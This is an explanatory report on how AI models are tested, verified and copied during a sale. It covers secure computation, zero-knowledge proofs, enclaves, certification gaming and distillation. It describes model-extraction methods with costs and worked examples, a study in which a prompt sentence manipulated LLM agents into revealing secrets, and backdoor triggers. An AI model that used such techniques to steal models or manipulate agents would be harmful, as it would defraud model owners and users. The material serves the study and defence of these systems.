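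The content of the model's answers matters as much as their number. If the buyer already has the correct answers to its test, a model that returns only a category or a final number gives it almost no new training data. The risk comes from buyers without the correct answers, such as the insurer that sorts its old claims during the trial, so the seller can reasonably ask a buyer to show that it has an answer key, perhaps by depositing the key with a third party. The risk is much greater when the trial returns pages of worked reasoning or long records of a model using software tools, because these are valuable training material even to a buyer that knows the final answers. In such a trial, the seller should limit the total number of tokens as well as the number of queries.

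Withholding logits also means the buyer needs a longer test. In Miller's example, a multiple-choice test would need 800 questions instead of 2,400 if it could use the probability the model gives the correct option rather than one sampled answer. Each of those 800 answers would reveal more, however, and most sellers of a general model will prefer to give the 2,400 plain answers.

### Tests that need more than answers

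A buyer who wants to train the model further on its own data needs to know how well the model learns. Querying the original model won't show this. The seller can run the training on its own servers and let the buyer query the result. The seller then keeps the weights, but the buyer needs a second allowance of queries and has to expose its data to the seller.

To let the buyer test speed on its own machines, the seller can send a dummy file with the same architecture and number format as the real model but random numbers in place of the trained weights. The chips do essentially the same arithmetic, so the buyer can measure the memory needed and the tokens produced per second. The file contains no training value, but it reveals the architecture, which some sellers keep secret. The measurement is rougher for a mixture-of-experts model, because random weights may distribute tokens among its experts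 differently from trained ones.

A request to inspect the model's internals is the hardest to satisfy. A defence ministry might worry that a model will behave differently when it sees a secret phrase. Even 2,400 good answers won't rule this out, because the phrase is unlikely to be in the test. Its experts would have to study the weights and the numbers the model computes as it runs. They can do this in the seller's building, on a machine without a network connection, and leave with only their notes.

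The seller can grant these requests in stages. A buyer might start with the seller's published scores and a 400-question trial, which is enough to reject a model that is ten points too weak. Only the one or two remaining candidates need the larger trial. The seller can share the dummy file early because it gives up little by doing so, but fine-tuning and inspection should wait until the two sides agree on a price. At each stage the seller can ask for something in return, such as proof of identity, signed terms or a deposit that counts towards the purchase. The buyer can hold back part of the price until the replay succeeds.

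A neutral evaluator can shorten this process. *Train ’n Trade* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2023) designs a market in which companies buy parts of one another's models through a broker. Before a trade, the broker receives both companies' weights, combines them, tests the result on its own data and privately tells each company how much it would gain. For the sale of a whole model, the seller would give the evaluator the weights, and the buyer would give it test questions with the correct answers. The buyer would get back only a score, so it would have none of the model's answers to train on, and the seller would never see the questions.

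The arrangement depends on the evaluator's honesty and security. The evaluator is one more place that holds the weights, but it needs them only briefly. If its chance of leaking them is 1% a year, holding them for two weeks adds a risk of about 0.04%. A seller who won't accept that risk can let the evaluator query the model on the seller's own server and give the buyer only the score. The seller will then see the test questions, and the buyer will still need the hash and the replay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the evaluator with software agents inside secure enclaves, with the information deleted if the two sides don't reach a deal.

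### When a seller misrepresents a model

Most of these precautions assume that the seller might cheat. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, used game theory to work out when it would. In their model, the seller publishes several versions of a model, with a price and a claimed quality for each, and the buyer orders one. The seller then decides which version to deliver, while the buyer decides whether to test it before paying. Testing costs a fixed amount. The buyer sets a pass mark of θ correct answers out of T, and a version with true accuracy α reaches it with probability

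Σ C(T, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵀ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = θ to T,

where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of T. Better versions cost the seller more per sale, because it has to compensate the owners of more training data. The sale happens once, and both sides know what the other stands to gain.

Li and colleagues proved that a seller in this position only ever delivers the version ordered or the cheapest one. If testing costs more than the buyer could lose by being cheated, the buyer never tests and the seller always delivers the cheapest version. If the test is affordable but too inaccurate to deter cheating, the seller always cheats, so the buyer rejects whatever arrives. If the test is cheap and accurate enough, the seller sometimes cheats and the buyer sometimes tests.

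For a perfectly accurate test, their formulas give the seller's probability of cheating as c/(p − u), where c is the cost of the test, p is the price, and u is the cheapest version's value to the buyer. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour needs five minutes to write and check each of 2,400 questions, so the test costs $20,000. The buyer orders a version worth $300,000 to it for $200,000, and the cheapest version would be worth $100,000. The seller then cheats 20% of the time. At that rate, the buyer breaks even on testing on average, because it spends $20,000 to avoid a $100,000 loss one time in five. If the seller cheated more often, the buyer would test every time.

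The same example shows why the seller also benefits from a cheaper test. Buyers allow for the risk of being cheated and for the cost of testing, so they won't pay the full $300,000. The seller can charge at most about $277,000 if the test costs $20,000, and about $295,000 if it costs $5,000. If the test costs more than $50,000, the seller can't sell the better version at any price. In simulations with five image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that when testing was free, 300 test images gave the buyer nearly the same benefit as knowing the quality outright. However, the classifiers' accuracies ranged from 86% to 95%, and versions closer in accuracy would take more images to tell apart.

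They also describe a "trading trap" in which a low price leaves the buyer worse off. A basic version costs $9 and is worth $11 to the buyer, while a better version costs $10 and is worth $1,000. If the buyer orders the better version and the seller sends the basic one, the buyer still gains $1 by keeping it, so it has no reason to test. The seller knows this and always cheats, so the buyer does best by ordering the basic version, for a gain of $2. If the better version cost $20, the buyer would lose money by accepting a fake and would have a reason to test. With a cheap and accurate test, it would gain about $980.

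The game is a better fit when the seller runs the model itself than when it delivers the weights. A seller that runs the model has more reason to swap in a smaller one, because it would need fewer chips to answer each question. A company that has already trained a good model saves almost nothing by sending a worse file. The game also doesn't consider that a seller may not have the model it advertises. The most important omission for a seller is the training value it gives away with every answer, since only the buyer pays for testing in the game. A longer trial benefits the seller only as long as it raises the price by more than the value of the extra answers.

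### What the buyer gives away

The buyer also reveals information by testing. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay called *The Reverse Information Paradox*. He argued that customers give up knowledge as well as money, because they have to reveal what they know to make AI useful. That knowledge leaks, he wrote, "trace by trace, correction by correction, eval by eval", where an eval is a test of a model. Nadella was mainly describing everyday use, but a test set may be the most revealing thing a customer sends. The insurer's 2,400 questions would show a seller which claims the insurer finds difficult and what kinds of fraud it looks for.

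The buyer can easily avoid some of this by keeping the answer key to itself, removing names and using old cases. It can also hide the important questions among irrelevant ones, though the irrelevant ones use up some of its allowance. It should assume that a seller who has seen the questions may train on them, even unintentionally, so the same set won't be a fair test of that seller's next model. At $20,000 a set, writing new questions is a significant expense for a company that tests new models every few months.

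The buyer may also reveal how much it is willing to pay. In the simplified market Huang and colleagues analysed, the broker never tells the seller how much the buyer would gain, but the seller can calculate upper and lower limits on that gain from the other numbers the broker discloses, and set its price accordingly. Hiding the order from the seller doesn't help, at least in the game Li and colleagues studied. When the seller must choose what to deliver without knowing which version the buyer ordered, the buyer never tests and the seller always delivers the cheapest version.

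Nadella recommends that companies write their own private tests and keep their software independent of any single model, so that they can switch. This is good advice for a buyer, although Microsoft sells the cloud services that many companies would use to follow it. He also wants customers to have the right to train their own models on the answers they buy. *‘Paying for intelligence twice’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he criticised AI companies for restricting distillation. A seller should refuse this right during a trial, because a buyer needs only the scores to decide. A bank that has paid for a million answers about its own customers has a much stronger claim to reuse them.

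## Proving a model's quality without showing the model

In a hosted trial, the seller sees the buyer's questions and the buyer sees the model's answers. Three techniques let both sides learn the score while giving away less. In secure multi-party computation, several computers calculate the score together without any of them holding the model or the test in readable form. With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller calculates the score alone and then convinces the buyer that it did so correctly. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to read, can hold both sides' secrets while it runs the test.

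### Hiding the test from the seller

The hospital in the earlier example offers only the price of a disappointing model, so it never gets a good one. Economists call this a market for lemons. George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) adds that buyers often have access to the information they need but lack the resources to work it out. Anyone could have measured a Volkswagen diesel's exhaust on an ordinary road, but nobody can test a car in every condition, and Volkswagen knew which conditions the regulators used. Some Fiat engines reportedly switched off their emission controls after 22 minutes, when the German test lasted 20.

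The seller of an AI model can do the same. Buchsbaum and colleagues proved that for any finite test there is a model that answers every question in it correctly and every other question wrongly. Such a model only has to look up the test's answers. No seller would build such a model, but a seller who knows the questions can fine-tune on them and get a model that does better on the test than on other questions.

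A buyer can prevent this by writing new questions for every seller, at $20,000 a set in the earlier example. It can also test all the sellers on the same day, as the College Board does with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. In 2017 the board needed only seven versions of the exam for 1.8 million students. With multi-party computation, the seller never sees the questions and can't train on them, so the buyer can use them again.

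The method splits each secret number into random pieces, called shares, and gives different shares to different computers. For example, one unit of a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the seller's weights are 2 and 1 and the buyer's inputs are 3 and 2, the correct output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. To keep the arithmetic small, everyone records only the last digit of any number. The seller splits each weight into three digits whose sum ends in that weight, and the buyer does the same with its inputs.

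| | Secret | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First weight | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Second weight | 1 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| First input | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Second input | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

Server A gets shares 1 and 2 of every number, server B gets shares 2 and 3, and server C gets shares 3 and 1. Each server's missing share could be any digit from 0 to 9, so a server can't learn anything about the secret from the two it holds.

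The product of the first weight and the first input is (7 + 1 + 4) × (6 + 2 + 5), which expands into nine small products. For each of them, some server holds both factors. Server A calculates 7×6 + 7×2 + 1×6 = 62 and keeps the last digit, 2. Server B calculates 1×2 + 1×5 + 4×2 = 15 and keeps the 5. Server C calculates 4×5 + 4×6 + 7×5 = 79 and keeps the 9. These three digits add up to 16, which ends in 6, the product of 2 and 3. For the second weight and input, the servers get 7, 3 and 2, which add up to 12 and so end in 2, the correct product. Each server then adds its own two digits and again keeps only the last digit, which gives 9 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C. When they publish these totals, anyone can add them up to 18 and take the last digit, 8, as the answer.

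A real protocol uses much larger numbers, and the servers mask their totals with random numbers that cancel out, because the totals depend on the secrets. In a full network, this unit's output would only feed into the next layer, so the servers would pass each other fresh shares of it instead of publishing it. Comparisons take more work than multiplications, because no server can determine from its own shares whether a hidden number is above zero.

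Buchsbaum and colleagues ran such a calculation on three Amazon servers, using a protocol that stays secure if one of the three cheats. Their model predicted the return on a loan from 48 facts about the borrower, using 32 decision trees with 16 end points each. Scoring a customer's data took 15.4 seconds, including 13.5 seconds of interaction between the servers. Each server exchanged about 125 MB with the others. The experiment hid a borrower's data from a lender, so it was not quite a trial of a model for sale. It is also weak evidence about language models, because 32 such trees contain only 480 comparisons, while a language model does billions of multiplications for each token. Researchers have since run language models this way, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still describes the overhead as significant and attributes much of it to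 communication.

The buyer and the seller learn only the score. Since the buyer can't see the model, it can't design a test to make this particular model fail and then demand a discount. But the seller has to trust the servers, because any two of them together hold all three shares and can rebuild the weights by secretly sharing files. If the buyer, the seller and a neutral company each run one server, the seller has to trust the neutral company not to help the buyer.

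The score also reveals something about the test, because a seller who submits many slightly different models could work out which changes help. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore proposed adding random noise to the score and telling sellers only whether they passed. They proved that a buyer with n test cases can then judge roughly n² models before needing new ones. But to separate models ten points above the pass mark from models ten points below it with 90% confidence, their formulas require about six million questions. The method probably works much better than the proof guarantees, but a buyer with 2,400 questions can't rely on the proof.

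Homomorphic encryption, which Amorós and colleagues used in the protocol described earlier, needs no extra servers. In a toy version, the buyer picks a secret number, 97, and hides each input by adding a multiple of 97 to it. The input 3 becomes 3 + 5 × 97 = 488, and the input 2 becomes 2 + 8 × 97 = 778. The seller applies its weights, 2 and 1, and returns 2 × 488 + 1 × 778 = 1,754. The buyer divides by 97 and gets a remainder of 8, which is the model's output on the original inputs, 2 × 3 + 1 × 2. This version is easy to break, so real schemes add random noise to every encrypted number. The noise grows with each operation and would eventually make the answer unreadable, and the extra work of controlling it makes the method slow for a network with many layers.

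### Proving the score

With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller runs the model and gives the buyer evidence that it ran correctly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for almost any kind of model. The seller starts with a commitment, a hash of the weights like the one in a hosted trial.

Software then turns the model into a circuit, a list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is right. For the unit above, the equations would be 2 × 3 = 6, 1 × 2 = 2 and 6 + 2 = 8, with the weights hidden. Finally, for each test question, the seller produces a proof that it knows weights that match the hash and satisfy all the equations. The buyer can check the proof in a few seconds without seeing the weights.

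Checking is quick because the seller must encode the whole calculation in polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the buyer checks one point chosen at random from an extremely large set, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

The seller still sees the questions. If it sends the buyer all the proofs in a bundle, the buyer also gets every answer, which South and colleagues warn could be used to train a copy of the model. A further proof that adds up the results can hide the answers and reveal only the score, but it takes more computing. The circuit also reveals the model's general type, such as a transformer, the usual design for language models.

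The buyer doesn't have to trust the seller, but in this system both rely on a setup procedure that generates public random parameters. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate them could forge proofs. Many people contribute to the procedure, and it is secure as long as at least one of them destroyed their part. Newer systems based on hash functions don't need this step.

The main problem in 2024 was the amount of computation that proofs required. A proof took South and colleagues 0.1 seconds for a regression with about 30 parameters and 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800. A small transformer with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes per token, and the prover needed a 219 GB file. If each of the insurer's 2,400 questions needed a one-token answer, proving them all would take 77 days on one machine. Proving time depends more on the number of operations a model performs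 than on its number of weights. A decoder for generating faces had four times as many weights as the transformer but took under two and a half minutes.

Proofs have since become much faster. In 2025 *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that can prove an answer from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about 22 seconds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites another 2025 paper's figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion weights. By November 2026 Anthropic had built FlashProve and used it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion weights for each token. Solberg describes FlashProve alongside his own system in *Sable* (2026).

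| Model and prover | Weights | Proving time | Weights hidden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer, South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| Llama-2-7B, zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for a whole run | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

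These systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable. The zkLLM result comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a different protocol that needs far less computation. The buyer can check that protocol's proofs in 12 milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights, so it doesn't suit a seller who wants to keep the weights secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for Llama-2-70B that check only a sample of the layers, from a single run with test parameters.

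Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and he calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all. He therefore recommends the system for open models, whose weights are already public.

At FlashProve's speed, the seller could prove 2,400 multiple-choice answers to the insurer in about six hours on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, as long as each question fits in 1,024 tokens. The proofs would total about 45 GB. Longer answers are harder to prove because, by default, FlashProve checks only that one token is the model's top choice. It can check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Even so, it is now practical for a seller of a large language model to prove the results of a purchase test, which was impractical two years earlier.

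FlashProve would be slow for everyday use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same prompt. Song also objects that FlashProve proves a different model from the one normally run. Normal inference uses floating-point numbers, which don't always round the same way. Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so they use an integer-only version of the model. FlashProve's version of Maverick ranks a different next token first than the usual model does at 7% to 9% of positions in two sets of test text.

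This discrepancy is a manageable nuisance in a sale. The seller can deliver the integer version that it proved, or deliver the original and let the buyer replay some questions, as in a hosted trial. The original will probably be slightly better, since Solberg found that his integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.7 points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

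### Checking the model after the sale

A customer who buys API access also wants to know that the seller keeps running the model whose quality it proved. South and colleagues suggest letting the customer challenge any answer. The seller must then prove that a model with the same hash gives that answer to that question. This lets the seller answer at full speed and later prove only the answers the customer challenges.

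A modest number of random challenges is enough to catch regular cheating. If the seller uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 59 challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A seller who can't produce the proof fails the challenge. A customer might reasonably pay for the challenges and get the money back, with a reward, if the seller fails one. The proof shows only that the committed model could have given the same answer, not that it was the model that ran. A challenge therefore won't expose a cheaper model that happens to give the same answer to a simple question, but the customer hasn't lost much in that case.

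Song tries to avoid the integer version by checking random samples of the floating-point calculation that actually produced the answer. With the default settings, a seller could skip almost half the computation or substitute almost half the tokens without failing the check. The check can still catch a seller who sends a whole request to a cheaper model, since every part of the calculation is then wrong. Lowering the limit on skipped or substituted work from a half to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. The largest response proof that Song reports in full is for a model with 0.6 billion weights, a far smaller scale than FlashProve's.

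### Negotiating inside an enclave

Stephenson and colleagues worked out how Arrow's paradox affects a seller with a secret, such as an invention. An investor could use whatever it saw for free, so the seller reveals nothing and they make no deal. The investor gets nothing, and the seller gets only what the invention is worth without the investor's help.

One proposal is to have a software agent for each side negotiate inside an enclave. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent everything. If both accept a price, the enclave releases the secret and the payment together. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the whole session, so the buyer can't use what its agent saw and the seller has no reason to hold anything back. Under a standard model of bargaining, the two split the gain from the deal equally. For example, a secret worth $10 million with the buyer's help and $4 million without it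 would sell for $7 million.

This result assumes that the enclave is secure. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that no provider can steal it alone. Thieves would have to share the proceeds, and each extra thief would make discovery more likely. The secret is safe if its value is below a threshold, which rises with the number of providers who would have to collude, the chance of catching each one and the penalty. For a single provider, the threshold is the penalty multiplied by the odds of getting caught (the chance of being caught divided by the chance of escaping). With a $50 million penalty and a 50% chance of getting caught, a provider would be deterred from stealing anything worth up to $50 million. With a 90% chance, the threshold would be $450 million.

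If the secret is worth more than the threshold, the seller should reveal only part of it, which still leaves both sides better off than no deal. This is hard to do with a model, because half of its weights may be useless to a buyer. A seller whose weights are worth more than the threshold would therefore do better to go back to a hosted trial. The threshold also depends heavily on the chance of catching a thief who reads an enclave's memory, and the theory includes no method for measuring that chance.

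Agents make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues also give the buyer's agent a maximum budget and let the seller's agent reject low offers. In one of their examples, the budget lets the buyer tolerate 50% larger payment errors before it would be better off without the arrangement.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how language models behave in the seller's position. Over 2,000 runs, they had ten models answer a buyer's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored the replies from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything). The average score was 0.30 when the prompt told the model that it wasn't in an enclave and 0.45 when it told the model that it was. The average was 0.47 when a software check also appeared to confirm the enclave, and 0.09 when the check failed.

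All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed much less. In theory, the agents should have revealed everything, but on average they revealed less than half. In an earlier trial with the strategy game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in this way made fewer and weaker alliances.

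None of these models ran in a real enclave, and the check was simulated. The researchers also assumed that a model that reveals more believes more firmly that it is safe, which may not be true of every model. Newer models may behave differently too. But a sentence in the prompt was enough to raise disclosure by almost half, which should worry a seller because a dishonest buyer could write it.

Selling a model requires much less judgement from the agents than selling an invention. A fixed program can load the weights, run the buyer's questions, compare the score with an agreed pass mark and release the model if it passes. Both sides can read the program before they agree to it, and neither side can change the result by persuasion. Agents would be more useful for open-ended inspection, such as the defence ministry's search for a secret phrase that changes a model's behaviour. The enclave runs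 the model almost as it would run anywhere else, so it needs far less computing than a proof, but both sides have to trust the chip's maker and the people with access to the machine.

### How a valid proof can certify a bad model

An insurance company may want to prove to a regulator that its model for deciding claims is accurate, but also to save money by rejecting as many claims as it can. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how it could do both without breaking the cryptography. If the company gets the regulator's test questions before it commits to a model, it can train the model to answer those questions correctly and reject nearly all other claims. Every step of the proof is still valid, because the model does answer the test questions correctly and the company does use the model it committed to.

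In the paper's experiments on standard datasets, models could score over 99% on a 1,000-case test and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. A model could also treat men and women equally in the test and almost completely unequally afterwards. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data didn't reveal this, because the company could add extra copies of the test cases until the two looked alike. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

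Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems for certifying models and found six at least partly open to this kind of attack. Three of the six didn't specify when the provider sees the test but suggested using public datasets, which the provider can download in advance. The cryptographers had proved only that a model scores well on a particular test, but readers could easily assume it would also score well on similar cases. One system, which certified that a company had protected the privacy of people in its training data, failed even without a leaked test. The company could include several copies of a person's record, which weakened the protection that the proof was supposed to guarantee.

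Luck and colleagues fix this by having the seller commit to the model before the buyer draws a random test from the kind of cases it cares about. The seller then proves the model's score on that test. This is the same rule as committing to a file before a hosted trial, but they also proved a limit on how often a model much worse than claimed can pass. Suppose the seller claims an error rate of t. The buyer accepts if the error rate on the test is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for bad luck. If the true error rate is above t + 2δ, the model passes with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of questions.

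With 10,000 questions and a margin of two points, this probability is below 0.1%. A one-point margin needs 40,000 questions. The insurer's 2,400 questions give a four-point margin at the same confidence, so a model that passes could be up to eight points worse than the seller claimed. This guarantee is much weaker than the two-point margin in the earlier table because the formula covers the worst case and uses 99.9% confidence rather than 95%. A buyer willing to accept more risk can use a shorter test.

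A zero-knowledge proof, like a hosted trial, shows the buyer's test questions to the seller, so the buyer can't safely reuse them. A buyer that needs to test many models may do better with multi-party computation or an enclave, which can keep the questions secret. With either method, the seller should still commit to its model first, because it may have bought the questions from someone on the buyer's staff.

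### What the buyer still has to judge

None of these methods shows whether the buyer has chosen the right test. An insurer that draws its questions from last year's claims can get a valid proof of 95% accuracy for a model that fails after a flood, when the claims look different. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. The product is an elephant, and the buyer didn't think to ask about its feelings or the 40 gallons of water it drinks a day. The risk of missing such questions is their main argument for letting an agent inspect the whole secret, though an agent can also fail to ask the right question.

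A proof also can't show that the seller had the right to sell the model, since a stolen copy gets the same score and satisfies the same equations.

For the seller, the main limitation is that these methods protect the model only until the sale. A customer can still distil the model afterwards, and proving that each answer came from the committed model doesn't make the answers less useful for distillation. The proofs could even help a dishonest customer by confirming that none of its training data came from a cheaper substitute.

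## How much of a model can be copied from its answers

A customer who copies a model from its answers gets either the seller's own weights (exact recovery) or a distilled imitation (a functional copy). A functional copy may have a different architecture and far fewer weights, and it may match the original at some tasks and fail at others.

Researchers score copies by accuracy and fidelity. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, define them for a test of N inputs:

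accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the original, g is the copy, yᵢ is the correct answer to input xᵢ, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Two models that each sort 90% of insurance claims into the correct category could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of the claims, depending on how many of the same mistakes they make.

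A rival that wants a product to sell cares about accuracy, and would be happy with a copy that was more accurate than the original. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to predict the original's answers, such as a fraudster who practises on a copy of an insurer's fraud detector until a false claim gets through. For that purpose, Oliynyk and colleagues list a third score, transferability, which is how often an input designed to fool the copy also fools the original.

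### Solving for the weights

Exact recovery is easiest for logistic regression, a simple and common formula for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

A customer who sees p can reverse the conversion, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. The customer also chose the inputs x, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. There are d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

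Suppose a model that predicts loan defaults has two inputs. It returns a probability of 0.269 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.119 for (0, 1). Reversing the conversion gives −1, 1 and −2. The first result is β, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. Three queries are enough to recover the whole model, however many loans the seller trained it on.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on commercial services, then copied those models from their answers. Copying a logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Copying a model that predicted people's income on Amazon's service cost $0.15 and took 1,485 queries, including those needed to find out how the service grouped numbers into ranges before applying the weights. The whole process took two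 and a half minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits cost $0.07 and took 650 queries.

The equations for a neural network aren't linear, so the customer has to search for weights that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 weights, 11,125 queries gave a copy that matched the original's answers more than 99.9% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues used a copied face-recognition model to reconstruct recognisable pictures of all 40 people in the original's training data.

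A seller can make a model harder to copy by returning only the predicted category, without the probability. Copying a logistic regression to 99% agreement then took 827 queries on average, about 20 times as many as with probabilities. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, those queries cost about eight cents. A company that sells a small scoring model through an API should therefore assume that any regular customer can copy it, and charge for something else, such as updates or support.

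These methods don't extend to a whole language model. Most exact methods for neural networks require changing an input by a tiny amount and measuring how the output changes, which an outsider can't do when the inputs are tokens. A language model also has several kinds of layer that those methods can't handle, and billions of weights.

### The last layer of a language model

A customer who gets the right kind of answers from a language model can recover one layer, the last, almost exactly. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a weight matrix with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, producing a logit for every token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and hidden widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

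For example, a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two has a last layer with two columns, A and B, so every set of logits is a weighted sum of A and B.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Column A (secret) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Column B (secret) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Logits for prompt 1 (2A + B) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
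| Logits for prompt 2 (A + 3B) | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 9 |
| Logits for prompt 3 (3A + 4B) | 3 | 4 | 10 | −1 | 17 |

The customer sees only the last three rows, but can tell that the third set of logits is the sum of the first two. The logits for any further prompt will also be a mixture of those two sets. The rank is the smallest number of sets from which all the others can be mixed, and here it is two, the same as the hidden width. In a real model, the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches the hidden width, h, and then stops.

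*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this argument to estimate the already public widths of six open models. Five of the estimates were correct to within one. The estimate for the sixth, a small version of GPT-2, was 757 instead of 768 because 11 of the model's dimensions do almost nothing.

The customer can also recover the last layer from the same rows, but only multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix. It can't tell columns A and B from another pair, such as A + B and A − B, because the earlier layers could have mixed that pair to give the same logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can't be removed completely for a standard transformer.

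Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. But OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, which helps keep a model to a fixed set of words. Customers could combine these two features to work out the remaining logits. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models.

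| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not attempted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two widths for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently discovered the same leak, and they published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their queries cost under $1,000.

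OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had calculated that the method costs about ten times as much if customers can't use both features in the same query. The features had seemed harmless. As far as is publicly known, nobody was attacking the models when the researchers reported the problem.

A seller loses little if only the last layer leaks. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, that layer has 131 million weights, under 2% of the model. The width also gives a rival a clue to the model's overall size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to recover the ones before it. They left open whether exact recovery was a greater danger than distillation. For a large language model, distillation still looks like the greater danger.

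### Training an imitation

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested functional copying on models built from BERT, Google's publicly released language model. The "seller" fine-tuned BERT for a task, and the "customer" fine-tuned its own copy of BERT on the seller's answers. The customer had none of the seller's training data, and its questions were made from Wikipedia text or, in some experiments, were random strings of words.

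Copying a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative took 67,349 queries and cost $62. The copy was right 91.4% of the time, against 93.1% for the original, and a copy made with a tenth as many queries was right 89.6% of the time. Returning only the predicted category, without probabilities, lowered the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three tasks tested. The same precaution makes a logistic regression 20 times as expensive to copy, but it had little effect here because the copies could be trained on the categories alone.

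The cheapest copy cost the customer about $5 and answered yes-or-no questions about a passage with 66.8% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%, so the copy closed only a third of the gap between that baseline and the original. A copy made with fifty times as many queries, for $516, closed about three quarters of it.

Krishna and colleagues also measured fidelity on a reading-comprehension test, where the copy's answers matched the original's with a score of 86.6 out of 100. Five models trained on the seller's own data, differing only in their random starting point, matched one another with a score of 90.4. The copy was therefore almost as close to the original as a retrained version would have been.

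These attacks were cheap partly because both sides had started from the same public model, so the customer only had to copy the fine-tuning. Many models on sale today are also adapted from public ones, for example to read medical letters.

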